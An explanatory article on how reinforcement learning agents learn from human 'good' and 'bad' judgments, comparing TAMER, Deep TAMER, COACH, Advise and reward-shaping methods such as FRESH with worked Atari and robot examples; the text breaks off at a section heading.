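# Learning from human evaluative feedback in deep reinforcement learning, and whether visual explanations speed it up

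## What is evaluative feedback, and what could a visual explanation add to it?

Evaluative feedback is a person's judgment of how well an agent is behaving. In reinforcement learning, the agent is a program that learns a task by trial and error, and this feedback can supplement or replace the score that the task provides. The trainer, who gives the feedback, watches the agent and responds with "good" or "bad", or with a number.

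In the Atari driving game Enduro, the player tries to overtake as many cars as possible. A trainer watching an agent play might press a key for "good" when it steers left into the open lane to pass a slower car. If the agent then stays in its lane behind the next car and runs into it, the trainer might press "bad". In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version of this game with human trainers, who watched replays of the driving and judged it whenever they chose.

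### The game as a learning problem

At each step $t$, the agent receives a *state* $s_t$, picks an *action* $a_t$ (steer left, steer right, accelerate, brake) and receives a *reward* $r_t$, a number from the game, such as 1 for every car it overtakes. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, the state is a stack of the last four screen images, because a single image does not show which way a car is moving. The agent chooses actions using its *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

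The reward for a single step is a poor guide to driving. Pulling out into the open lane earns nothing at that moment, and the point arrives only once the other car is behind. Many algorithms therefore estimate the *Q-value*, the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

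The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Averaging the Q-values over the actions that the policy would take gives the value of the state, $V^\pi(s)$, and the *advantage* is the difference between the two:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the agent is behind the slow car, where steering left is worth 12 points and braking is worth 8, and the current policy does each half the time. The state is then worth 10, so steering left has an advantage of +2 and braking −2. A trainer's "good" might refer to the reward, the Q-value or the advantage, and algorithms such as TAMER and COACH are based on different assumptions about which.

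In a small grid world, a program can keep its Q-values in a table with one entry for each state and action. That won't work here. Four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels contain 28,224 numbers, and no table could list every combination of them. The word "deep" means that a many-layered neural network takes the place of the table. Images go in, one Q-value per action comes out, and training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$. The best-known example is the Deep Q-Network (DQN) of 2015. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it, DQN passes four consecutive frames through three convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, and then through a fully connected layer. Training moves the estimate $Q(s,a;\theta)$ towards the target

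$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

which is the reward just received plus the best value that the network predicts for the next state $s'$. The symbol $\theta^-$ stands for an older copy of the weights, frozen for a while so that the target does not shift with every update. DQN exceeded human-level scores on 29 of 49 Atari games in this way. But the network has to learn two things from one stream of rewards: what in the picture matters, and what to do about it.

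### Why the agent needs so much practice

An *environment sample* is one step of interaction between the agent and its task. DQN used many of them, training for 200 million frames on each game, or 38.5 days of uninterrupted play (*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, 2021). Across all 49 games, that comes to about 5.2 years (*Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, 2021). Human players can reach an acceptable standard within minutes, according to *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020).

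Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow*, trace the slowness to two properties of neural networks. First, each update to the weights must be small, since a large one would overwrite what the network had learned. Second, a generic network starts with very weak assumptions about the task (a weak "inductive bias"), so it can fit almost any pattern but needs a lot of data to settle on the right one. A human beginner at Enduro already knows that cars are solid objects and that the sky doesn't matter, but a network has to learn this from data.

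The task adds difficulties of its own. The agent has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict, and when the reward does come it has to work out which of many earlier actions earned it, a difficulty known as credit assignment. *Statistical limits and conditional complexity in real-world reinforcement learning* gives a standard lower bound for problems with a finite set of states $S$ and actions $A$. To estimate every Q-value to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, any algorithm needs in the worst case on the order of

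$$\frac{|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

samples. The cubed term is the price of looking ahead: raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by a thousand. Real games are kinder than the worst case, because what an agent learns about one stretch of road carries over to the next, provided that it has picked out the features that the two stretches share.

These figures describe early methods, and later ones need far less data. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, compared published training curves and found that sample efficiency on Atari had doubled every 10 to 18 months. Researchers now commonly use the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows 100,000 interactions per game. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) equates this to 1.85 hours of play. Progress is uneven across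 games, though. On Alien, the best of four algorithms in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) averaged about 1,200 points under that limit, compared with 7,128 for a human and 185 for random play. Its score was therefore roughly 15 percent of the way from random to human play.

A trainer's judgment might reduce the number of samples an agent needs because it comes early. "Good" follows the lane change within a second or so, before the game has awarded anything, which makes credit assignment easier. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) bases its argument for real-time human feedback on this immediacy. Judgments can also steer exploration, so that the agent spends less time on actions that a person can see are hopeless. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that arguably any reinforcement learning algorithm will find a high-reward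 policy more quickly if it includes human knowledge. That claim seems too strong because it assumes that the knowledge is right and that the algorithm attaches it to the right action, even though the same survey points out that people always respond with a delay.

### Judging, showing, advising, comparing

In evaluative feedback, the trainer rates what the agent has just done. In a demonstration, the trainer performs the task and the agent learns to imitate it. With action advice, the trainer names the action the agent should take in a given state, such as "steer left". In preference learning, the trainer watches two clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. Fine-tuning language models also usually relies on comparing two outputs, so many people now use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean preference learning alone.

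Evaluative feedback is useful because it requires little skill from the trainer. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach, who can't match the athlete's performance but can still tell good from bad. Demonstrations and advice require someone who knows the right action, but they carry more information than evaluative feedback. A rating of "bad" rules out one action in one state, without showing which other action would have been better or why the chosen one was bad.

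*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, an earlier survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), reports that learning from preferences can work with human feedback amounting to as little as 1 percent of the agent's actions. But fewer responses may not mean less work for the person giving them, because the 2021 survey adds that watching two clips and choosing between them may take more time or thought than a simple judgment.

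### Four meanings of "faster"

A claim that a form of feedback makes training faster can mean that it reduces any of four quantities. Environment samples are the steps of play the agent needs to reach a given standard. Dorner defines sample efficiency as $1/S$, where $S$ is that number of steps, so halving the steps doubles the efficiency. Feedback samples are the individual judgments the trainer gives. The trainer's clock time is the minutes or hours the trainer spends. Trainer burden includes the trainer's attention and effort as well as time.

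These need not move together. Suppose a trainer can teach the same standard of driving in two ways, by judgments alone or by judgments with the relevant car marked on the screen. The numbers are invented:

| | Judgment only | Judgment plus marked car |
|---|---|---|
| Environment samples | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Feedback samples | 600 | 360 |
| Seconds per judgment | 2 | 5 |
| Trainer's clock time | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |

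Marking the car cuts both kinds of sample by 40 percent and lengthens the session by half. It is probably the better method if the agent is a physical robot that wears out with use, but not if the agent is a simulation that costs almost nothing to run and the trainer is a busy specialist. A shorter session can also be more of a burden. Guan and colleagues let trainers adjust the playback speed, and a trainer who doubles it gives the same judgments in half the time but may well find the session more tiring. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) list cognitive load and time demand as separate parts of how easy feedback is to give. They note that the two usually rise together, and suggest measuring the load with questionnaires or ratings.

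Guan and colleagues capped their own session with human trainers at 30 minutes. Trainers who only judged gave 2,405 judgments on average, and trainers who also explained gave 2,026. If both groups used the full half hour, each explained judgment took about 19 percent longer. Guan and colleagues conclude that the explanations added little burden. That is fair for time, but a count of judgments doesn't measure how hard the trainers had to concentrate.

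An experiment's design may also tie two of the four quantities together. In the same paper's simulated trials, the agent asked for feedback once every four episodes, so an agent that needed fewer steps also received fewer judgments. The 35 percent savings in environment samples and in feedback samples were therefore a single result. Testing whether each judgment had become more informative would require varying the amount of feedback separately from the amount of play.

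A system can also use far more samples than another yet need much less computing time. According to Dorner, DQN processed 200 million frames in 9.5 days, while the later system MuZero processed 20 billion in 12 hours on much more powerful hardware. Computing time takes up the trainer's time only when the trainer has to wait for it.

### Two directions of visual explanation

When a person responds "bad" to the collision, the agent learns that its action in that state was wrong, but not that the car ahead was the reason. The state also includes the edges of the road, the horizon and the score display, and the network may need many more collisions to learn to distinguish the car from the rest of the picture.

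The trainer can also show which part of the image the feedback is based on. In Guan and colleagues' example, a self-driving car brakes correctly at a junction, and the trainer approves and points to the STOP sign as the reason. In Enduro, the trainer would mark the car ahead. Such marks, usually boxes drawn on the image, are called a *trainer's visual explanation*. They provide some of the inductive bias that a generic network lacks by showing it which parts of the image its decision should depend on. EXPAND, Guan and colleagues' method, uses the boxes to discourage the network from responding to anything outside them. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, describes another method, in which a second network learns from the boxes to predict the important regions of new images and passes its prediction to the agent. Drawing boxes requires no more driving skill than judging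 does, since a person can point to the sign without knowing the ideal angle of the steering wheel.

Information can also flow from the agent to the trainer. Software can compute a *saliency map* from the agent's network, an overlay that marks the regions that matter for its decision, and show it to the trainer. This is an *agent's visual explanation*. If the agent brakes behind the slow car and the map highlights the score display, the trainer has grounds to suspect that the agent braked for a bad reason, and can watch for situations where the habit will cause trouble. Metz and colleagues assign the two directions to different fields. Interactive machine learning studies how people get information into the agent, and explainable AI studies how they get it out.

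Trainers' explanations and agents' explanations are easy to confuse because researchers in both fields use the word "explanations" and work with similar-looking heat maps, but the two would speed up training in different ways. A trainer's explanation goes directly into the learning algorithm as extra data, and it helps if the marks are correct and the algorithm uses them well. An agent's explanation doesn't change the algorithm, so it can help only through the trainer. For that to happen, the map has to reflect what drives the network, the trainer has to read it correctly and give different feedback as a result, and that feedback has to teach the agent more than the old feedback would have. If any of these steps fails, training is no faster, and it may be slower because looking at maps takes time.

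Evidence for one direction is therefore not evidence for the other. If boxes drawn by a trainer cut the number of samples by a third, people might still be unable to make sense of a saliency map. The two directions also need different experiments. Guan and colleagues ran most of their comparisons with a *synthetic trainer*, a program that stands in for the human. Agents that had already mastered the games supplied the judgments, and hand-written rules marked the player's car, the lanes and the vehicles ahead. This is a reasonable way to test what an algorithm does with correct marks, but testing an agent's explanation requires people, because a program that already has the right answer gains nothing from a heat map.

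## How does an agent turn "good" and "bad" into a policy?

An algorithm that learns from evaluative feedback has to give each judgment a mathematical meaning. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) sorts existing methods by how they interpret a judgment, and three algorithms represent the main interpretations. TAMER treats a judgment as a value that the agent should learn to predict. COACH treats it as an estimate of the advantage. Advise treats it as a possibly mistaken label for whether an action is the best choice.

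In an example with a single "bad", the agent is again behind a slow car in Enduro, but now there is also a car in the left lane. The example allows only two actions, steering left and braking, to keep the numbers simple. The agent steers left, and the trainer presses the key for "bad", which the software records as −1.

### TAMER: a value to predict

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". They suppose that the trainer has an internal function $H(s,a)$, the judgment that he or she would give to action $a$ in state $s$. The agent fits a feedback model $\hat{H}$ to the judgments it receives, and in each state it takes the action with the highest prediction:

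$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$$

When a judgment $h$ arrives, the prediction moves part of the way towards it. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far:

$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left[h - \hat{H}(s,a)\right]$$

Suppose the prediction for "left" is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1. A "bad" (−1) gives an error of −1 − 0.2 = −1.2, so the prediction falls by 0.12, to 0.08. The agent will brake next time if its prediction for "brake" is 0.1, but if that prediction is 0.05, it will steer left again and need a second "bad" before it switches.

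TAMER optimizes only for the next judgment, which a project page from the University of Texas at Austin describes as a discount factor of 0. The trainer's judgment already takes later consequences into account, much as a Q-value does. For example, someone who presses "bad" as the car drifts left is thinking of the collision about to happen. Knox and Stone conclude that the agent faces an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the state and action as the input and the judgment as the label.

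The agent also doesn't explore randomly. Knox and Stone found that the trainer's criticism usually causes enough exploration, because each "bad" lowers the prediction for a poor action until another action has a higher one. This won't uncover a good action that the trainer has never thought of. When the trainer is silent, TAMER leaves its predictions unchanged, because the trainer may be distracted, or satisfied and finished.

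Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. An earlier reinforcement learning method, RRL-KBR, cleared 5 lines at that point and needed 120 games to reach 50. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Nineteen people also trained agents on Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb out. Over 20 episodes, these agents collected more reward on average than two tuned versions of a standard algorithm, Sarsa(λ), although the agents of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the better version. Human feedback sped up early learning but did not raise peak performance. In both tasks, the feedback model was linear and used features chosen by the researchers, so the agents did not have to learn features from images.

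### Which moment was the "bad" about?

By the time the trainer presses the key, the agent has moved on. The Mountain Car agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and Knox and Stone assume that nobody responds in under 200. They therefore divide each judgment among several recent steps. They choose a probability density $f_{delay}$ for the time a trainer takes to respond, and weight each step by the probability that the trainer was responding to it. For a step that lasted from $t^s$ to $t^e$ and a judgment at time $t^f$, the weight is

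$$w = \int_{t^f - t^e}^{t^f - t^s} f_{delay}(t)\,dt$$

For Mountain Car, every feedback delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was assumed to be equally likely. A 0.15-second step that falls wholly inside that 0.4-second window therefore gets 0.15/0.4, or 37.5 percent, of the credit for the judgment.

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) needed a much longer window for the Atari game Bowling. It spread each judgment evenly over delays from 0.2 to 4 seconds (from 0.28 in a later comparison). At 20 frames per second, 76 frames share the judgment, and each gets about 1.3 percent of it. The agents learned less well when Warnell and colleagues tried a density with most of its weight in the first second, even though most of the frames in the longer window show nothing worth judging. Their trainers tended to wait to see how many pins fell, and pressed the key two to four seconds after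 the throw. Reaction time was only a small part of that delay. The right window therefore depends on the game and on what the trainer is waiting to see, and someone has to choose it in advance.

TAMER and Deep TAMER also use the weights differently. In TAMER, the weighted sum of the predictions in the window should equal the judgment. Deep TAMER compares each prediction with the judgment separately, using the loss

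$$\ell = w\left[\hat{H}(s,a) - h\right]^2$$

If two steps have equal weight and predictions of −2 and 0, and the trainer then gives a judgment of −1, TAMER changes nothing because the weighted sum is already −1. Deep TAMER moves both predictions towards −1. Warnell and colleagues suspect that Deep TAMER's update is closer to what people mean, since a trainer usually judges an action rather than the total over a stretch of play.

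### Deep TAMER and the Bowling study

Deep TAMER replaces the linear feedback model with a neural network that takes in the two latest screen images, a total of 51,200 numbers. Fifteen minutes of judgments are far too few to train a large image network from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues did most of the training beforehand with an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the screen to 100 numbers and a decoder tries to reconstruct the screen from them. The training images came from an agent that acted at random. They then froze the encoder and used the human feedback to train only a small network on top of it. That network has two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four actions, for a total of about 2,000 adjustable weights.

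Deep TAMER's encoder learns what to keep by reconstructing images, not from the trainer's feedback. It may therefore discard a small object that decides the game but covers very few pixels. This seems to have done no harm in Bowling, but the method doesn't guarantee that the encoder will keep such objects.

Deep TAMER stores every judgment, together with the steps in its window, in a *feedback replay buffer* so that the agent can learn from it more than once. The agent learns from a new judgment at once, and every 10 steps it also learns from a random batch of stored ones. Trainers gave a judgment about every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the agent made roughly four updates from new feedback and ten from stored feedback. The reuse takes computing time but no extra effort from the trainer.

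In the study, each of nine trainers played two games of Bowling and then spent 10 minutes practising on an agent. The experimenters then reset the agent, and the trainer taught it for 15 minutes, or about 18,000 steps of play. Trainers typically gave on the order of 1,000 judgments in that time. Nine trainers followed the same procedure with the original, linear TAMER.

The highest possible score was 270. Earlier deep reinforcement learning agents had scored between 35 and 70 after days of training. Warnell and colleagues plot their agents' scores as learning curves but don't give the final averages as numbers. On those curves, the average Deep TAMER agent passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes and an expert human player's after 15. All nine Deep TAMER agents did at least as well as the people who trained them, and six did better. In the same time, the linear TAMER agents didn't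 learn anything useful, and neither did agents trained with Double DQN or A3C, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game score alone.

However, bowling suits the method unusually well. A throw shows its result within seconds, so a trainer can judge it almost immediately, whereas an algorithm that relies on the game's reward gets little information. Warnell and colleagues tried only this game, and one in which mistakes take a minute to show would be a harder test. Their comparison with TAMER changed the network, the loss and the reuse of feedback together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The TAMER baseline, a linear model of raw pixels, was also weak. The 15 minutes exclude the practice session and the random play that trained the encoder.

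The Deep TAMER result was an early one from a small group of people. *CREW* (2024) and *GUIDE* (2024) later recruited 50 people each. Both used a version of Deep TAMER as the baseline for a newer method, and *GUIDE* used one adapted to continuous actions.

### COACH: a judgment relative to current behaviour

If the feedback comes from a fixed function $H(s,a)$, the same action in the same state should get the same judgment, however well the agent has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing a patch of green cells. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

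The dog was not learning at all. For two rounds it followed one of three scripts. It walked straight through the green cells ("bad"), took a detour around them ("alright"), or took the shortest permitted path ("good"). In the third round every dog took the detour, and MacGlashan and colleagues compared the responses to its first step:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | The detour, by comparison | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
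|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | An improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | No change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | A decline | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if it followed bad behaviour and to punish it otherwise. Such feedback is *policy-dependent*, because it varies with what the agent usually does. This result is hard to explain with a fixed $H$.

The study gives weaker support to MacGlashan and colleagues' further proposal that feedback resembles the advantage. When a dog always takes the detour, taking it once more is neither better nor worse than its policy, so the advantage is zero. Participants still punished this dog, on average even more harshly than the dog that had got worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps people lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of correction. The study shows that trainers judge behavior against a standard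 that changes, but that standard needn't be the agent's current policy.

The better argument for the advantage is that it reproduces what skilled animal trainers do. Suppose the left lane in Enduro is open again, and steering left is worth 12 points, braking 8 and running into the slow car 2. While the agent nearly always runs into the car, the state is worth about 2, so braking has an advantage of about +6. Once the agent nearly always steers left, the state is worth about 12, and the advantage of braking falls to about −4. A trainer who follows the advantage will therefore praise braking at first and discourage it later. Praise for the best action also fades as the agent learns to choose it. If the agent chooses only between steering left and braking, the advantage of steering left is +2 when the agent steers left half the time, but only +0.4 when it steers left nine times in ten.

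COACH, which stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", builds on a standard family of algorithms. In an *actor-critic* algorithm, the actor is the policy, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. The *policy gradient* then makes better actions more probable:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, A^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

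The gradient term is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of the action. The advantage sets how far to go in that direction, or whether to go the opposite way. COACH removes the critic and puts the trainer's feedback $f$ where the advantage was:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

In the example of "bad" feedback for steering left into an occupied lane, the policy could store one preference number for each action and turn these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each number by the sum of the exponentials. If "left" has a probability of 0.6, the gradient is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the "left" preference and −0.4 for the "brake" preference. Multiplying by the feedback $f = -1$ and a step size of 0.1 changes the preferences by −0.04 and +0.04. The probability of steering left drops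 from 0.60 to 0.58.

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this is an ordinary policy gradient, and it converges to a policy that no small change can improve. Meeting that condition depends more on the trainer than on the algorithm. The trainer can't see the policy and has to guess it from the agent's behaviour, and a key that sends only +1 or −1 gives the sign of the advantage but not its size. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when it receives advantage feedback.

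COACH handles late feedback in two ways. It shifts each judgment back by a fixed number of steps, and it applies the judgment to an *eligibility trace*, a running sum of recent gradients in which older steps count for less:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They shifted the feedback by six steps, about 0.2 seconds. For ordinary judgments, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so a step lost half its weight in less than half a second. A stronger button, worth +4, let the trainer approve of a whole course of behaviour. It used a $\lambda$ of 0.9999, so a step took almost four minutes to lose half its weight.

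One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours in this way, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. The cause is TAMER's update rule. Suppose the trainer taps "good" three times quickly, the software adds the taps up to +3, and TAMER's prediction rises to 2.5. A single "good" later is worth only +1, which is less than the prediction and so lowers it, to 2.35 with a step size of 0.1. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect deliberately. They taught the robot to stay still whenever the ball was in view, then rewarded it once more for doing so, and it drove off. In COACH, by contrast, a "good" always makes the action more probable.

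This demonstration had a single expert trainer, and the robot's image features were designed by hand to pick out the ball and a cylinder. The TAMER fault occurs only when taps add up. If "good" always counts as +1, the prediction approaches 1 from below and further praise can't lower it.

### Deep COACH in Minecraft

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) gave COACH a neural network that works from pixels. Like Warnell and colleagues, they trained an encoder in advance, on 10,000 images from random play, and used the feedback to adjust only two small layers after it.

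Deep COACH also uses a replay buffer, but reusing old feedback is harder when the feedback depends on the policy. A "bad" from ten minutes ago judged how the agent behaved then. Deep COACH stores windows of up to 10 steps, each window ending with a judgment, and records how probable each action was at the time. When it replays a window, it multiplies each step's gradient by the ratio of the action's current probability to its old one. If steering left had a probability of 0.6 then and has 0.3 now, the step counts half as much. This corrects for how often the agent would now take the action, but not for the possibility that the trainer might now judge it differently.

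The other addition is a strong bonus for *entropy*, which is highest when all actions are equally probable. The bonus keeps the actions' probabilities close together, so a few judgments are enough to change which action is most probable. Arumugam and colleagues wanted trainers to see their feedback take effect, since people who see no change get frustrated and give up. For the same reason, the agent always takes its most probable action, although the theory behind the update requires it to choose at random according to the policy's probabilities.

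The researchers tested Deep COACH in Minecraft, slowed to a fifth of its normal speed, in a walled room of 10 by 10 blocks. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. In one task it had to reach a gold block in the middle of the room. An episode scored 200 minus the number of steps taken, or −200 if the agent hadn't arrived within 200 steps. This score was used only to measure progress, and the agent never received it. In the other task the agent had to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Two of the researchers did all the training, teaching each task in 10 to 15 minutes with fewer than 100 cues.

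Over five trials on the gold block task, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER agents both reached the block consistently after a few episodes. A linear version of COACH sometimes settled on a single action that feedback could not change. The two deep methods differed more on the patrol task, which had three trials. Deep COACH agents circled the room with occasional lapses, from which they nearly always recovered. Deep TAMER agents stopped frequently, and in some trials they permanently forgot what they had learned. Arumugam and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the time window. Feedback on a left turn and on a right turn soon afterwards applied to overlapping steps, and the agent ended up turning back and forth. As with Deep TAMER, the results appear as curves rather than as a table of final scores.

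The total of fewer than 100 cues isn't comparable to the 1,000 or so in Bowling, because an empty room with three actions is a much simpler task. The trainers had also designed the algorithm, knew which one they were training, and had set the parameters by what they call a prolonged but informal search. Arumugam and colleagues say they are not claiming that most users would succeed, and they leave tests with ordinary trainers to later work.

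They also note that the trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, and take this as a sign that the feedback was policy-dependent. This would be weak evidence on its own, because most of the early feedback was negative, and a trainer who mainly corrects mistakes will stop giving feedback once the mistakes stop. The trainers' feedback to Deep TAMER also declined.

### Advise: a label that may be wrong

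*Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, treats a judgment as evidence about which action is best. Their 2013 algorithm, Advise, assumes that the trainer knows the best action, but that each label is correct only with probability $C$ because of slips and noise.

Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether "left" is the best action. If it is, each "good" has probability $C$ and each "bad" has probability $1-C$. If it isn't, the two probabilities swap. Let $d$ be the number of "good" labels minus the number of "bad" ones. Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence into the probability of the hypothesis, then gives

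$$P(\text{left is best}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}$$

With $C = 0.8$ and a single "bad", $d$ is −1 and the probability is 1.25/(1.25 + 5) = 0.2. A later "good" would return $d$ to 0 and the probability to 0.5. If the trainer were right only 55 percent of the time, the same "bad" would lower the probability only to 0.45.

When exactly one action is best, a label on one action is also evidence about the others. If the only options are steering left and braking, a "bad" label for steering left raises the probability of braking to 0.8. If accelerating is a third option, the same label lowers the probability of steering left to 0.11, and braking and accelerating get 0.44 each.

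Like DQN-TAMER, Advise uses human feedback to supplement the game's own reward, not replace it. The agent also learns from the reward, using a method that gives the probability that each action is best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the feedback and rescales the products to add up to 1. If the feedback gives "left" 0.2 and "brake" 0.8, and the agent's own experience gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, and the agent steers left 27 percent of the time.

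Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a synthetic trainer on tiny versions of Pac-Man (a 5 by 5 grid) and Frogger (a 4 by 4 grid). They compared it with three methods that convert labels into rewards or bonuses whose size someone has to tune. For each method, they measured how much reward it added over 300 episodes, as a fraction of the maximum, compared with an agent that had no trainer. With a correct label after every action, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of the other methods gained 0.58 and 0.16. With labels after half the actions, 80 percent of them correct, Advise gained more than the best alternative in Frogger (0.22 versus 0.09) but less in Pac-Man (0.13 versus 0.25).

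Advise needs an estimate of $C$. When the true value was 0.8 and the algorithm used 0.55, the benefit almost vanished. Using 1.0 helped in these two games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating $C$ can lead to a poor policy, especially when labels are rare. Their tests involved no people, but Zhang and colleagues report in their 2019 survey that later work validated Advise with human trainers.

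The three algorithms respond very differently to repetition. Suppose the agent keeps steering left in the same state and the trainer says "bad" every time, with the same step size and accuracy as before:

| | Start | After one "bad" | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER: predicted judgment of "left" | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.58 |
| COACH: probability of steering left | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Advise: probability that "left" is best | 0.50 | 0.20 | about one in a million |

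TAMER's prediction levels off at −1, because the agent learns nothing more from a "bad" it already expects. In COACH the probability keeps falling, but "brake" becomes the more probable action only after the fifth "bad". Advise becomes almost certain, which is justified only if the trainer's errors are independent. A trainer is unlikely to press the wrong button by accident ten times in a row, but one who misjudges the gap between two cars will probably make the same mistake every time, so ten of that trainer's labels provide little more information than one.

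Advise also counts labels separately for each state, which works on a small grid where the agent often returns to the same states. With screen images, the exact same state rarely recurs, so nearly every count would stay at −1, 0 or 1. A deep version would need a network that applies each label to similar screens too.

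## How is feedback combined with the task's own reward, and what happens when the trainer leaves?

An agent that learns only from judgments can't improve beyond what its trainer can judge. If two moves both look fine and the trainer presses "good" for each, the agent can't learn which is better. This is probably partly why TAMER's Tetris agents learned quickly but peaked lower than agents that learned from the score.

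The task's own reward has a different weakness. It often comes too late to show which action earned it. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes this reward as "poor yet flawless" and human feedback as rich but flawed. The reward is flawless only by definition, because it determines what counts as good play, so even a carelessly written reward would be flawless in this sense.

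In TAMER+RL, a person first trains a TAMER agent and then leaves. The finished feedback model $\hat{H}$ then guides a second agent that learns from the task's reward. Because the reward alone defines the goal, the influence of $\hat{H}$ has to fade. Otherwise, the agent might settle on behaviour that gets a high score from $\hat{H}$ but earns less reward.

### Adding feedback to the reward

*Reward shaping* adds the predicted judgment to the reward, with a weight $\beta$:

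$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\hat{H}(s,a)$$

The rest of the learning algorithm does not change. In Enduro, the agent would now receive a small reward for pulling out into the open lane.

But a trainer's judgment already takes future consequences into account, and a reinforcement learning agent counts them again when it sums its rewards over time. Suppose the model predicts +1 for every step the agent spends alongside a slower car, and $\beta$ is 0.2. An agent that passes in five steps collects 1 point from the feedback model and 1 from the game, while an agent that stays alongside for 50 steps collects 10 points from the model without passing.

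*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) applied reward shaping to Atari games. Trainers watched replays, which they could slow down, and marked actions and situations as good or bad. They could also answer "not sure" or skip the rest of a replay. A feedback network learned from these marks to predict which action was best and whether a situation was good. The agent then received an extra reward of 0.2 for taking the predicted best action and 0.1 for reaching a situation the network rated as good.

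A neural network outputs a prediction for any image, even one unlike those it was trained on. FRESH therefore uses ten output branches for actions and ten for situations, each trained on a different random sample of the feedback, and ignores a prediction when the branches' outputs differ too much. In Bowling, the version with ten branches of each kind scored 187, 21.4 percent above a human expert, while a version with one of each scored below the expert on average.

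FRESH measures disagreement between the action branches by the standard deviation of the numbers assigned to the actions they choose, although the numbering is arbitrary. If five branches choose action 1 and five choose action 2, the deviation is 0.53, which is below the threshold of 1, so FRESH keeps the prediction. If the branches split evenly between actions 1 and 4, they disagree just as much, but the deviation is 1.58 and FRESH drops the prediction. This flaw probably had little effect in Bowling, where about 97 percent of the action predictions passed the threshold.

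In Bowling, Double DQN had scored 70.5 and Deep TAMER about 180, so combining feedback with the game's reward added little to feedback alone. The evidence for combining them is stronger in Skiing, where the agent learns how many gates it has passed only at the end of the run. FRESH averaged −4,400 there, the same as a human expert and better than the feedback network when it chose the actions by itself. The trainer had to supply 5,000 judgments before the Skiing agent began to learn, compared with 500 for Bowling, and more during training. Xiao and colleagues took the competing algorithms' scores from earlier publications and averaged their own over five runs.

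### Steering the choice of action

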